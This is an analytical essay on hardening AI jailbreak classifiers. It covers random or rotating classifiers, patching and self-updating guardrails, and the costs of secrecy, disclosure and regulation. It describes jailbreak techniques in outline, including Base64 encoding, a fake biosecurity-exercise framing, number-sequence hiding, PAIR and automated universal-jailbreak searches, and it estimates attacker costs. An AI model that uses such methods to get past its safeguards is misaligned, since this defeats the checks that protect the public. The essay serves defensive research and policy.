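The image studies suggest that attackers testing a safeguard that chooses randomly between two classifiers should know both classifiers and the odds of each, and have time to adapt their method. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that they first check that their attack works with the randomness switched off. If it fails even then, the attack is probably faulty. Once it works, they can bring the randomness back gradually and see whether the success rate falls. They should also be allowed to average over as many random draws as they can.

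The testers need to decide in advance what counts as success. If a prompt gets through half the time, three reasonable rules give completely different results:

| Rule | Success rate | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many tries | 50% | A prompt injection in an email that the AI assistant reads once |
| At least one success in ten tries | 99.9% | A chatbot user who can resend a request |
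| Ten successes in ten tries | 0.1% | An attacker who needs ten answers and loses his account at the first block |

Athalye and colleagues sometimes used the last rule, which is the hardest for an attacker to meet, so their results are even stronger evidence against the defences. The same rule would make a test of a chatbot's safety far too easy for its developer to pass.

The test also has to include the alternative of running both classifiers on every request and blocking any request that either one flags. Comparing random choice only with a single classifier would show whether adding a second classifier this way helps, but not whether it is the best way to use one. The testers should set the thresholds so that every arrangement blocks the same share of harmless requests, then record how many queries and accounts the attackers use before they find a universal jailbreak.

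The results would show whether running both classifiers is worth the extra computing. If choosing one at random made attackers send three times as many queries, and running both made them send a hundred times as many, most developers would probably want to run both. If the two increases were close, choosing one at random would be better because it uses less computing.

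## Safeguards that change over time

If a developer chooses at random between two fixed classifiers, an attacker can study them for as long as he likes. A moving-target defence changes from time to time, which limits how long he has to study each version.

### Moving targets in network security

Someone trying to break into a company's network usually starts by finding out which machines it has and what software they run. Administrators seldom change either, so an attack prepared in March will probably still work in May. Security researchers proposed moving-target defences to remove this advantage.

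The designer of such a defence has to decide what to change, how to choose the new setting and when to change it. Some designs change a server's network address, and others change its operating system or the layout of a program's memory. The new setting can be random or follow a secret schedule. The change can come when a program starts, every few minutes, or after something suspicious happens.

The chapter *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* points out that a moving target needs many variants. For example, a company that switches between four operating systems will soon come back to the first one. The chapter concentrates on variants that software can generate automatically, such as memory layouts.

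### Guessing an address in memory

Many attacks make a program jump to code already in memory, so the attacker has to know where that code is. Address-space randomisation loads the code at a random position each time the program starts. A wrong guess usually crashes the program.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked PaX, a version of this defence, on a Linux machine running the Apache web server. PaX moved a whole library of code by one random amount, so a single correct guess revealed the position of everything in it. With 16 bits of randomness, the library had 2^16 = 65,536 possible positions, and the attack took 216 seconds on average.

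Apache handles requests in child processes, which copy their parent's memory layout. When a wrong guess crashed one, its replacement had the same layout, so the attacker could rule out that position. Finding the right one of N positions this way takes (N + 1)/2 guesses on average, which is about 32,800 here.

It might seem that the defender could stop the attack by choosing a new position after every guess. The attacker then can't cross anything off, and each guess has a 1/N chance of being right. If E is the average number of guesses he needs, he makes one guess and, unless it is right, is back where he started:

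E = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × E, so E = N.

That is 65,536 guesses, twice as many as before, so the attack would take about seven minutes instead of three and a half. Doubling the number of positions would have the same effect, which is why Shacham and colleagues say re-randomising more often adds at most one bit of security.

Critics objected that the conditions had suited the attacker, who seemed to be on the same local network as a server that accepted 150 connections at once. A slower connection would lengthen the attack, but re-randomising would still only double its duration. Adding bits of randomness would lengthen the attack far more. With 40 bits instead of 16, the same attack would take about 115 years.

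The number of bits can overstate the protection, however, if an attacker finds a shortcut. *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR's Weaknesses on 32- and 64-bit Systems* (Marco Gisbert, 2016) lists one flaw that reduced the randomness on some AMD processors by 87.5% and another that let attackers bypass the full defence on 64-bit Linux in less than a second.

Shacham and colleagues concluded that the only benefit of randomizing memory layouts on 32-bit machines was to slow down worms slightly. A worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another, and it would have to guess a new layout on each one. A chatbot doesn't get even this benefit if every account has the same classifier, because a prompt that works on one account will work on the rest.

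### When a change destroys progress

Re-randomising helped so little because an attacker who guesses whole addresses learns almost nothing from a wrong guess. It helps much more against an attacker who makes partial progress.

Suppose that a bug lets the attacker test the 16-bit secret one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so he needs an average of 128.5 guesses per byte, or 257 in total. If the defender changes the secret after every guess, learning the first byte doesn't help him, and he needs 65,536 guesses on average. Changing the secret therefore multiplies the number of guesses by 255, whereas it only doubles the number for an attacker who has to guess both bytes at once.

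Less frequent changes can also work. The table compares two searches that would each take ten days on average if the safeguard stayed the same. One attacker makes random tries, each with the same small chance of success. The other has to complete ten steps that each take a day on average, and every change sends him back to the first.

| Safeguard changes every | Average time with random tries | Average time with ten steps |
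|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 10 days | 10 days | 16 days |
| 5 days | 10 days | 156 days |
| 2.5 days | 10 days | About 25 years |

Changing safeguards over time is very effective against an attacker who works step by step if the changes come faster than the attacker can finish. Slower changes achieve little, and changes at any speed make no difference against an attacker who relies on luck.

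### Two conditions for a useful change

A change to a safeguard can stop an attacker's search only if it comes before the search ends and the new version does not share the weakness the attacker was exploiting. These conditions are related because an attacker who keeps some progress after the change needs less time to finish.

Suppose that a steady search takes T days without interruption, that the developer changes the safeguard every τ days, and that a share r of the attacker's progress survives each change. He completes τ/T of the search between changes. Just before any change he has his latest stretch of work, a share r of the stretch before it, r² of the one before that, and so on. The total can't exceed

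(τ/T) × (1 + r + r² + …) = τ / (T × (1 − r)).

He never finishes if this is less than 1, so the developer must change the safeguard more often than once every

(1 − r) × T days.

If none of the attacker's progress survives a change, a search that takes 33 days fails against a safeguard that changes every month. If 90% survives, the developer has to change the safeguard at least every three days to stop the same search. If all of it survives, the search succeeds however often the safeguard changes.

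Weaknesses shared between versions also matter after an attacker has found a working attack. If the attack has a probability s of still working on each new version, it works on 1/(1 − s) versions on average. At s = 0.9, a developer that replaces its classifier every month would be exposed to the same attack for about ten months.

### Deadlines for attacks on classifiers

A change to the safeguards might interrupt UK AISI's automated attack, which works through a series of increasingly difficult targets and carries its best prompts forward from each to the next. The remaining questions are how long the attack takes and how much of its progress would survive the change.

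Davies and colleagues attacked the version of GPT-5's classifier in use on 6 and 7 November 2025, which suggests that their 800,000-query search took no more than two days. No developer could retrain and test a classifier that often. But the researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, and in the earlier example an attacker with 20 rate-limited accounts needed 33 days to search against Anthropic's classifiers. Weekly changes would stop that attacker if each one wiped out more than about a fifth of his progress. Limits on accounts therefore make rotation practical, because they slow attackers enough for developers to keep up.

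A change that comes too late still forces the attacker to search again. If every monthly update completely broke UK AISI's attack, an attacker would have to spend another $330 each month, or about $4,000 a year, plus the cost of accounts. Most casual users wouldn't pay that, but a criminal group might accept it as a regular expense.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much progress survives an update to a commercial classifier. It presumably depends on what the developer changes.

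| What changes | What probably survives |
|---|---|
| The threshold | Any prompt that scores well below the new threshold |
| The classifier's instructions | Disguises that the classifier can't interpret at all |
| The weights, after retraining on similar data | Weaknesses that come from the data or the architecture |
| The underlying model or the architecture | Weaknesses that most language models have in common |

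Even the last kind of change may leave a lot in place, as McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack suggests.

Designers of image classifiers faced the same problem. MTDeep, a defence from the late 2010s, kept several neural networks and used game theory to decide how often to use each. The "MT" stands for "moving target", but MTDeep chose a network at random for each image, so it wasn't a moving target in the sense used here. Morphence, from 2021, came closer by replacing its whole pool of models after a set number of queries. Counting queries makes sense because an attacker's progress depends on how many he has sent rather than on how much time has passed. But Morphence made each new pool by altering and retraining the same original model, so some weaknesses could pass from one pool to the next.

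### Rotation and patching

Rotation means changing a safeguard on a schedule, whether or not anyone has attacked it, whereas patching means changing it because somebody has found a particular attack.

Rotation can interrupt an attacker's search for weaknesses even when the developer doesn't know about the search. But the developer then doesn't know which weakness to remove, so the new version may well have it too. A patch targets a known weakness, but it usually comes after somebody already has a working attack.

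A jailbreak that only a patch can stop keeps working until the developer notices and fixes it. If noticing it takes 60 days and fixing it takes five, cutting the repair to one day shortens the exposure only from 65 days to 61, so noticing the attack sooner would help much more.

Anthropic relies on patching, at least in what it has published, and several of its measures are meant to help it find attacks. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, although it says this has real drawbacks for its relations with customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also announces a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. The company promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class.

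### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could patch a filter after seeing very few attacks. They treat fast repair as an alternative to building a filter that nobody can beat, and note that attackers had publicly broken one of the best defences of the time within hours of its release.

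The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak. In their hardest test, they gave the defence one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained an input filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on these imitations. Attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, on average across three models.

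The researchers also tried a variant of each attack that the filter hadn't seen. For example, if the filter had learned from requests in a letter-shifting cipher, the variant used Morse code. The variants succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before, which is a large improvement but much smaller than the improvement against attacks the filter had seen.

Suppose an attack used to work half the time. The original would now work about once in 480 tries, and the variant about once in 30. An attacker who made 30 independent tries with the variant would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

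The gap between original attacks and variants was wider for a less resource-intensive kind of patch, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the examples. With one example of each attack, these rules cut the success rate of the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but they were much less effective against the variants. A developer that tested its patch only on the reported attack could easily overestimate how much it had fixed.

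The attackers in this study didn't adapt to the new filter. The researchers chose the variants in advance to stand in for people who modify a jailbreak after a patch, but a real attacker could keep modifying the jailbreak until it worked. The study also assumes that the developer can recognise harmful answers after sending them, so it measures how well a repair works but not how long the developer takes to notice an attack.

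All five methods that the researchers tried made the system refuse more harmless requests. The retrained filter caused the smallest increase, partly because they trained and tested it on the same collection of ordinary conversations.

### Guardrails that update themselves

Some researchers have tried to automate the whole process. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company. Its customer-service chatbot might be tricked into explaining how to avoid a toll. They found that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain English but only 12% of the same requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

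Their own filter measures how different each prompt is from those it was trained on, and updates itself when a prompt is too unfamiliar. It recognised 95.5% of the jailbreaks that were new to it. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against each new attack, though the slowest case took 38. After all the updates, it scored 85% on familiar kinds of prompt, compared with 80% for the much larger Llama Guard, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

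The researchers studied how well the filter spots new attacks, how fast it learns them and how much it forgets, but not how it would do against someone who had studied it. An attacker who knew that it looks for unfamiliar prompts would try to make his jailbreak look ordinary, and the filter might then not update.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu et al., 2026) describes a system that searches the internet for new jailbreaks and research papers explaining them, as often as its owner chooses. The system can also add a prompt to its records when the input check misses the prompt but the output check catches the answer. It caught 3.3% of attacks when it started with no records, and 80% after it had seen about 90 attacks.

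In the main tests, which began with full records, GuardrailAgent caught 93% to 94% of attacks on three old models with weak built-in safeguards. It caught every example of several well-known jailbreaks with fixed wording, but only 70% to 77% of attempts using PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies.

PAIR adapts to the model it attacks, but the published tests don't show an attacker adapting to GuardrailAgent itself by finding out what it blocks and waiting to see what it learns next.

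The feedback loop also can't learn from attacks that both checks miss. On one of the models, the input check missed 6.9% of attacks and the output check reduced that to 6.1%, so the system could learn from only about one in nine of the attacks that got past the input check. Some of the others may not have produced a harmful answer, but the system couldn't learn from any that did.

Automatic updates could help an attacker. If a filter learns to block whatever looks like a new jailbreak, someone could send it strange but harmless prompts, or post them online as jailbreaks, until it blocked honest users. Having a person review each update might catch this, but would slow the updates down.

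### The Fable 5 patch

The most public example of a patch involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded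 that the researchers had only got the model to do work that its safeguards block as a precaution.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. When the safeguards block a request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported the same. Users had already complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic didn't publish how many more false positives there were, but some increase was probably hard to avoid, because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may both begin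 by asking the model to find it.

The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for variants of it, and the results of *Rapid Response* suggest that the new classifier would do worse on those. Researchers from CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought they were extraordinarily strong.

The case shows that a developer can close a reported gap in less than three weeks. It provides little evidence about how a patch holds up while attackers respond to it, because Fable 5 was offline until the patch was ready.

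### Whether old attacks survive an update

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that updates hadn't helped against UK AISI's attack. The Anthropic researchers ran the attack against the company's deployed classifiers and got 135 attack strings from a single search. They combined these with 25 harmful biology requests and checked the resulting exchanges with the latest deployed classifier, which failed to block between 92% and 100% of them, depending on which of three Claude models had answered.

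The implications for updates depend on which version of the classifier the strings were made against. If it was an earlier version, the attack had survived at least one update nearly intact. If it was the version used in the test, the result shows only that the attack could still be run successfully.

The paper doesn't give the date of the search or specify whether the tested classifier was newer. Zihan Wang, who ran the attack for this paper, had also reproduced it for UK AISI's earlier paper, so the strings could come from that work or from a later search. The result is therefore good evidence that the attack could beat a deployed classifier, but it doesn't show that old strings keep working after an update.

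The sample is also small. The 92% rate comes from 23 of 25 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 99%.

The results for the other 27 jailbreaks in the same test are more encouraging for defenders, as most got almost nothing past the classifier. Many of the 27 came from Anthropic's bounty programme or from expert testers. The results would make sense if Anthropic had patched the attacks it knew about, but some of the jailbreaks may never have worked well, and general improvements to the classifier could have had the same effect.

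A few still worked. One, which presents the request as part of a government biosecurity exercise, got past the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models. Another, which hides the request in a sequence of numbers, got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but it also lowered the model's performance on science tests by about a third. UK AISI's attack lowered performance by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model much less capable.

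### What changes cost

Every change to the safeguards makes earlier tests less informative. People spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its launch, but the results apply to the safeguards as they were then, and only partly to those in place since July.

A developer can soon find out whether a new classifier blocks more harmless requests than the old one. It would need to run each version on about 860,000 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 0.05% to 0.06%. A large provider can do this quickly by running both versions on the same traffic.

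Measuring robustness takes a long time. In Anthropic's public test in 2025, people found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If a new version halved that rate, the developer would need roughly 180,000 hours of attacks on each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, which nobody could do every month. Rerunning old attacks takes much less time, but it shows only whether known weaknesses have come back.

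New versions can also be worse than the ones they replace. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that attackers can easily find. A developer that releases one version a year takes that risk once. If it releases one a month and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one version in the year has such a flaw is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

Each flaw would last only a month, so the safeguard would be weak for about the same total time on average. That may be acceptable if the harm grows with the number of successful attacks. It is worse if a single success could be catastrophic, because an attacker could save old prompts and try them on every new version until one worked.

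Frequent changes are also a nuisance to honest customers. A company that has built a product on a model may find that a request it relies on works one week and not the next, and it can't easily tell whether the fault is in its own software.

A developer could avoid much of the retesting by rotating among a few classifiers that it had already tested thoroughly. But it would then have the same problem as the company with four operating systems. An attacker who had beaten one classifier could keep his prompt and wait for that classifier to be used again.

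## What secrecy costs testers, users and the public

The main argument that secrecy weakens safeguards in the long run is that it limits testing. Safeguards need retesting every time a developer changes them, and testers who don't know how a system works can do only part of that job. Flaws in a hidden classifier may go unnoticed because few people have examined it closely, and outsiders have to rely on the company's own claims about how good it is.

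A developer that keeps its design from the public can still show it to a few testers who have signed confidentiality agreements. In Anderson's model of testing, hiding the design of mature software makes its flaws three to five times as hard to find. If the factor were five for a classifier, 740 hours of fully informed testing, or about two weeks' work for ten full-time testers, would be equivalent to the 3,700 hours people spent on Anthropic's public test in 2025.

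But ten testers have fewer ideas than a crowd. Only one of the 339 people in the public test found a clearly universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had picked ten of them at random, it would have had about a 3% chance of including that person. A company would choose more carefully, but it can't always predict who will think of something new.

Developers also decide which outsiders get access to their models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Many independent organisations test models through the same interface as ordinary customers, or get early access only briefly, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Even government testers rely on the companies' goodwill. UK AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Testers who depend on being invited back may hesitate to publish results that embarrass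 the company.

### What testers need

An outsider can prove that a system has a weakness by getting a harmful answer from it, without inside information. Inside information matters more when attacks fail, because they can fail for several reasons.

Suppose that testers send 10,000 attacks and 100 succeed. They can conclude that the current system lets through about 1% of attacks like theirs. But two very different systems could produce this result, if the model's refusals and the classifier's verdicts are independent:

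| | Model refuses | Classifier blocks | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed once someone defeats the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| System 2 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 100% |

Testers can tell these systems apart if the developer gives them a version with the classifier switched off. To test the classifier alone, they need a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists both kinds of access among the things outside assessors may need, along with the chance to retrain the model and non-public information about which safeguards and monitoring are in place.

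A classifier's scores show how close a failed attack came to succeeding. If the classifier blocks anything above 0.5 and most failed attacks scored 0.52, slightly different wording might get them through. If most scored 0.99, testers have more reason to trust the classifier. Testers who can't see the scores can't tell which is the case.

Documentation lets testers check whether a system does what its designers intended. For example, testers can recognise the programming error in Anthropic's private test as a fault if they know that an answer should stop as soon as the output classifier flags it. Documentation can also record which version was tested and whether account closures were switched off, and readers need both facts to interpret the results.

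*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a highest level of access in which evaluators see full internal reports and transcripts, including the developer's own analysis of how well its safeguards work. This would probably give the most accurate results, but it goes beyond current practice and would probably take more than 20 working days. To limit leaks, developers can use confidentiality agreements and secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments.

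According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI has already given UK AISI helpful-only models and let its testers read the reasoning its safety monitor produced before reaching a verdict. So confidential access on this scale is practical, at least for a government institute. It helps everyone else less, because they must trust both the testers and the company's decision about what the testers may publish.

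### What a blocked user can do

If a filter mistakenly blocks a microbiology student's question and the message names the restricted subject, she can reword the question, explain why she is asking or look elsewhere. If the message reads only "request blocked", she has to guess, and each wrong guess may bring her closer to losing her account. She also can't argue that the company misapplied a rule if she doesn't know what the rule is.

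It is even harder for her if the rule is about her rather than her question. If OpenAI mistakenly flagged her as high risk, Astra might refuse questions that it answers for her colleagues, and she would have no obvious way to find out why.

A developer can explain its rules without revealing how it enforces them. For example, Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, and a programmer can use it to tell whether a block was probably a mistake. An attacker can learn from the list which subjects to disguise, but he could have guessed most of them.

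Anthropic has announced that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's safeguards block, so a user can check such an answer more carefully or take the problem to another service. If the company rerouted her request without announcing it, she might blame Fable 5 for a poor answer or not notice that it was poor. A business comparing models would unknowingly test a mixture of the two.

The best argument for sending flagged requests to a weaker model without telling the user is that it hides from attackers whether they were flagged. UK AISI's automated attack needed to know this for each attempt, and a plausible answer from a weaker model would make it less clear. But attackers have a strong reason, which honest users lack, to look for signs of the weaker model, such as typical mistakes.

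Most of the people affected by a hidden filter would probably be honest. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is an attack. If its filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of everything else, it reroutes 90 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests to another model, so about 98% of the rerouted requests are harmless. Hiding the filter's threshold does these users very little harm, but hiding that the filter has intervened could lead thousands of them a day to rely on answers from the wrong model.

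### The price of opacity

Hiding a classifier can also make it less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that uses a classifier to approve or reject loans. Applicants can change their details to look better, for example by holding more credit cards, but this costs them something. An approval is worth 1 to them and a rejection −1, so they will spend up to 2 to turn a rejection into an approval, and a bank that expects this sets a higher threshold for approval.

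If the bank publishes its rule f, applicants respond to f. If it hides the rule, they form an estimate g from what happened to people they know, and respond to that. Let err(f, g) be the share of applicants that the bank misjudges when it uses f and they respond to g. The price of opacity is

err(f, g) − err(f, f).

One of the paper's simulations is simple enough to work through by hand. Applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applicants above 0 deserve a loan, and raising one's score by 1 costs 1. The bank's best rule is to approve scores of 2 or more. If the bank publishes this rule, it makes no mistakes, because all the applicants who deserve a loan, and no others, can afford to reach 2.

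Now suppose the bank hides the rule and applicants think the bar is at 1.9. Those between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to 1.9 and fail. Those between 1.9 and 2 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail. The bank therefore rejects 48% of all applicants by mistake, even though the real and imagined rules disagree on the starting scores of only 0.6%. If applicants overestimate the bar by the same amount, the bank mistakenly rejects only those between 0 and 0.1, about 4%, who wrongly conclude that they can't raise their scores enough to pass.

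Ghalme and colleagues let simulated applicants learn the rule from examples. The price of opacity was about 0.5 with very few examples and levelled off at about 0.3 after roughly 100, even though the applicants' estimates were by then close to the real rule.

The paper also gives a condition under which hiding the rule must raise the bank's error. Everyone whose result changes when the bank hides its rule goes from approval to rejection. Call their share of all applicants E, and let e be the bank's error rate with a published rule. Those among them who didn't deserve a loan were mistakes under the published rule, so they make up at most e. Hiding the rule corrects these mistakes and adds at least E − e new ones, so the price of opacity is at least

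(E − e) − e = E − 2e.

If a bank's published rule misjudges 5% of loan applicants, hiding the rule makes the bank less accurate whenever secrecy changes the result for more than 10% of applicants. Below that level, secrecy could make the bank more or less accurate. It can reduce errors if most of the people refused a loan because the rule is hidden didn't deserve one.

Ghalme and colleagues also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending site. When applicants knew the rule, the bank's classifier was roughly 84% accurate, about the same as a simple classifier would be if nobody gamed it. Hiding the rule lowered its accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant had few examples to learn from, and by about four when each had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the deserving applicants were rejected when they would have been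 approved under a published rule. One simulated applicant would have got a loan if she had left her details alone, but she changed them because nearly everyone she knew had been rejected, and she was rejected too.

The bank suffers because it designed its rule for people who know the rule. If it could predict how applicants would misjudge a hidden rule, it could allow for their mistakes, but Ghalme and colleagues consider that assumption less realistic.

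Unlike the bank's applicants, most honest chatbot users don't have to adapt to the rule at all, because developers generally try to let ordinary requests through as they are. A loan applicant in the model also applies only once, while an attacker can try thousands of times, so a hidden filter may not hinder him for as long as it would an applicant. And the price of opacity counts every mistake equally, but a developer worried about biological weapons might accept a thousand wrong refusals to stop one attack.

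The paper's model fits better where honest people have to do something extra to get help. For example, a company might want its AI to help security researchers test an exploit only if they first state whose system they are testing. If the company keeps this condition secret, the AI will turn away many of the people it was meant to help. The paper therefore supports telling users what they need to do, but it is a weaker argument for publishing the classifier itself.

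### Reporting a jailbreak

Outsiders learn things about a safeguard that its developer may not know, and they need a way to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 companies offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI jointly published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post about applying software security practices to AI safeguards. The post welcomes bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. It recommends that developers define what counts as success, address known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. It also warns that sorting through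 reports can take a lot of work and having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. It leaves open how public such programmes should be and what to do about an attack that works on several companies' models.

Confidentiality agreements make that last problem worse. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that people who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological and chemical risks can't publish what they find without permission. Anthropic's terms apply even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If not, the first company can repair its safeguard while other companies' models stay exposed.

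Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself, so both would benefit from better terms. But the alternatives they describe seem poor. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

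Anthropic now runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the government forced the model offline. The programme doesn't pay, but anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies what they find, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic has no such programme for biological jailbreaks, perhaps because a leak could do more harm.

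The case for letting researchers publish after a repair assumes that developers can repair the flaw. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. *Rapid Response* gives each side some support, because its retrained filter worked much better on attacks it was trained on than on variants of them. A description published after the repair could therefore help someone find a variant that still works.

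Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep complete prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could still describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes, and could warn governments and other developers. Eventually, they would like an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, tell every affected company and publish figures on how many jailbreaks people find and how long repairs take. It would follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. The public would then learn how well companies respond without getting a list of working attacks.

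Researchers can also publish a result but withhold part of the method, as Davies and colleagues did with UK AISI's automated attack. This makes it harder for other scientists to check the work. But Anthropic, which had no reason to exaggerate the attack, confirmed that it had succeeded against the company's classifiers and would have met the bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. If the company whose safeguards were attacked confirms a result, readers can be fairly confident in it without seeing the full method.

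### What the law requires developers to publish

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outsiders to judge whether its safeguards work. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

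For users, the law requires developers to publish any general restrictions on how people may use a model, and a way to contact the company. It doesn't require them to disclose thresholds, training data or a classifier's design. If a filter blocks a user's request, the user can contact the company, but these provisions don't entitle them to an explanation or an appeal.

Under SB 53, a company may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The redaction clause doesn't require the company to send that text to the state. However, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the unredacted text could be useful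 evidence if an investigator later asks for it.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must also regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain either through a records request. The definition of an incident mostly covers actual harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a company that learns of a universal jailbreak before anyone has done harm with it apparently doesn't have to report it as an incident.

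The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, though they needn't do so for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". They must keep detailed records for at least ten years. They must also give evaluation teams training data, test sets and earlier results where appropriate, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes.

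The code asks for summaries, so a company can leave out most details of a safeguard without redacting anything. An advantage of California's approach is that a marked redaction shows readers that something is missing, which they may not notice in a summary.

Redaction is easiest to defend for details that help attackers much more than they help readers. Readers learn almost nothing about a model's safety from knowing that a classifier's threshold is 0.62, but that number could help someone who has built a copy of the classifier. A company can also publish a withheld detail later if secrecy turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't make a published detail secret again. And if companies had to publish everything they wrote about their safeguards, they might write less down, which would leave regulators with less information too.

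The case for publication is strongest for test results. A report could state how long outsiders tested a safeguard, what they knew, how many attacks worked and how quickly the company fixed them. Attackers would gain little from these figures, but customers could use them to compare companies. Companies want to look safe, so they may be tempted to hide bad results. If a company removes a passage for "cybersecurity", only someone with the full text, such as a regulator, could tell whether it contained a dangerous detail or an embarrassing number.

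### Who could be told what

Since these arguments concern different information, a developer can accept both of them by deciding separately what to tell each audience.

| Audience | What it needs | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The rules, notice of blocking or rerouting, and a way to appeal | Leaving out scores and how the filter detects violations |
| Selected testers | Scores, versions with single safeguards removed, documentation and earlier results | Confidentiality agreements and secure enclaves |
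| Independent researchers | A way to report flaws, the standard for judging them and permission to publish eventually | A delay for repairs, and keeping working prompts secret |
| Other developers | Attacks that may work on their models, and repairs | Agreements on sharing information |
| Regulators | Full versions of redacted documents, incident reports and serious unrepaired flaws | Strict limits on who may read them |
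| The public | How much testing outsiders did, what they found and how long repairs took | Leaving out working attacks |

A serious weakness that the developer can't repair is the hardest item to place in this table. Businesses that rely on the safeguard need to know about the weakness, but telling thousands of customers is nearly the same as publishing it. The developer could instead give these businesses a threat model that states the safeguard's limits, so that they could add their own protections. Attackers would learn that the safeguard can be bypassed, which they probably suspected, but they would still have to find out how.
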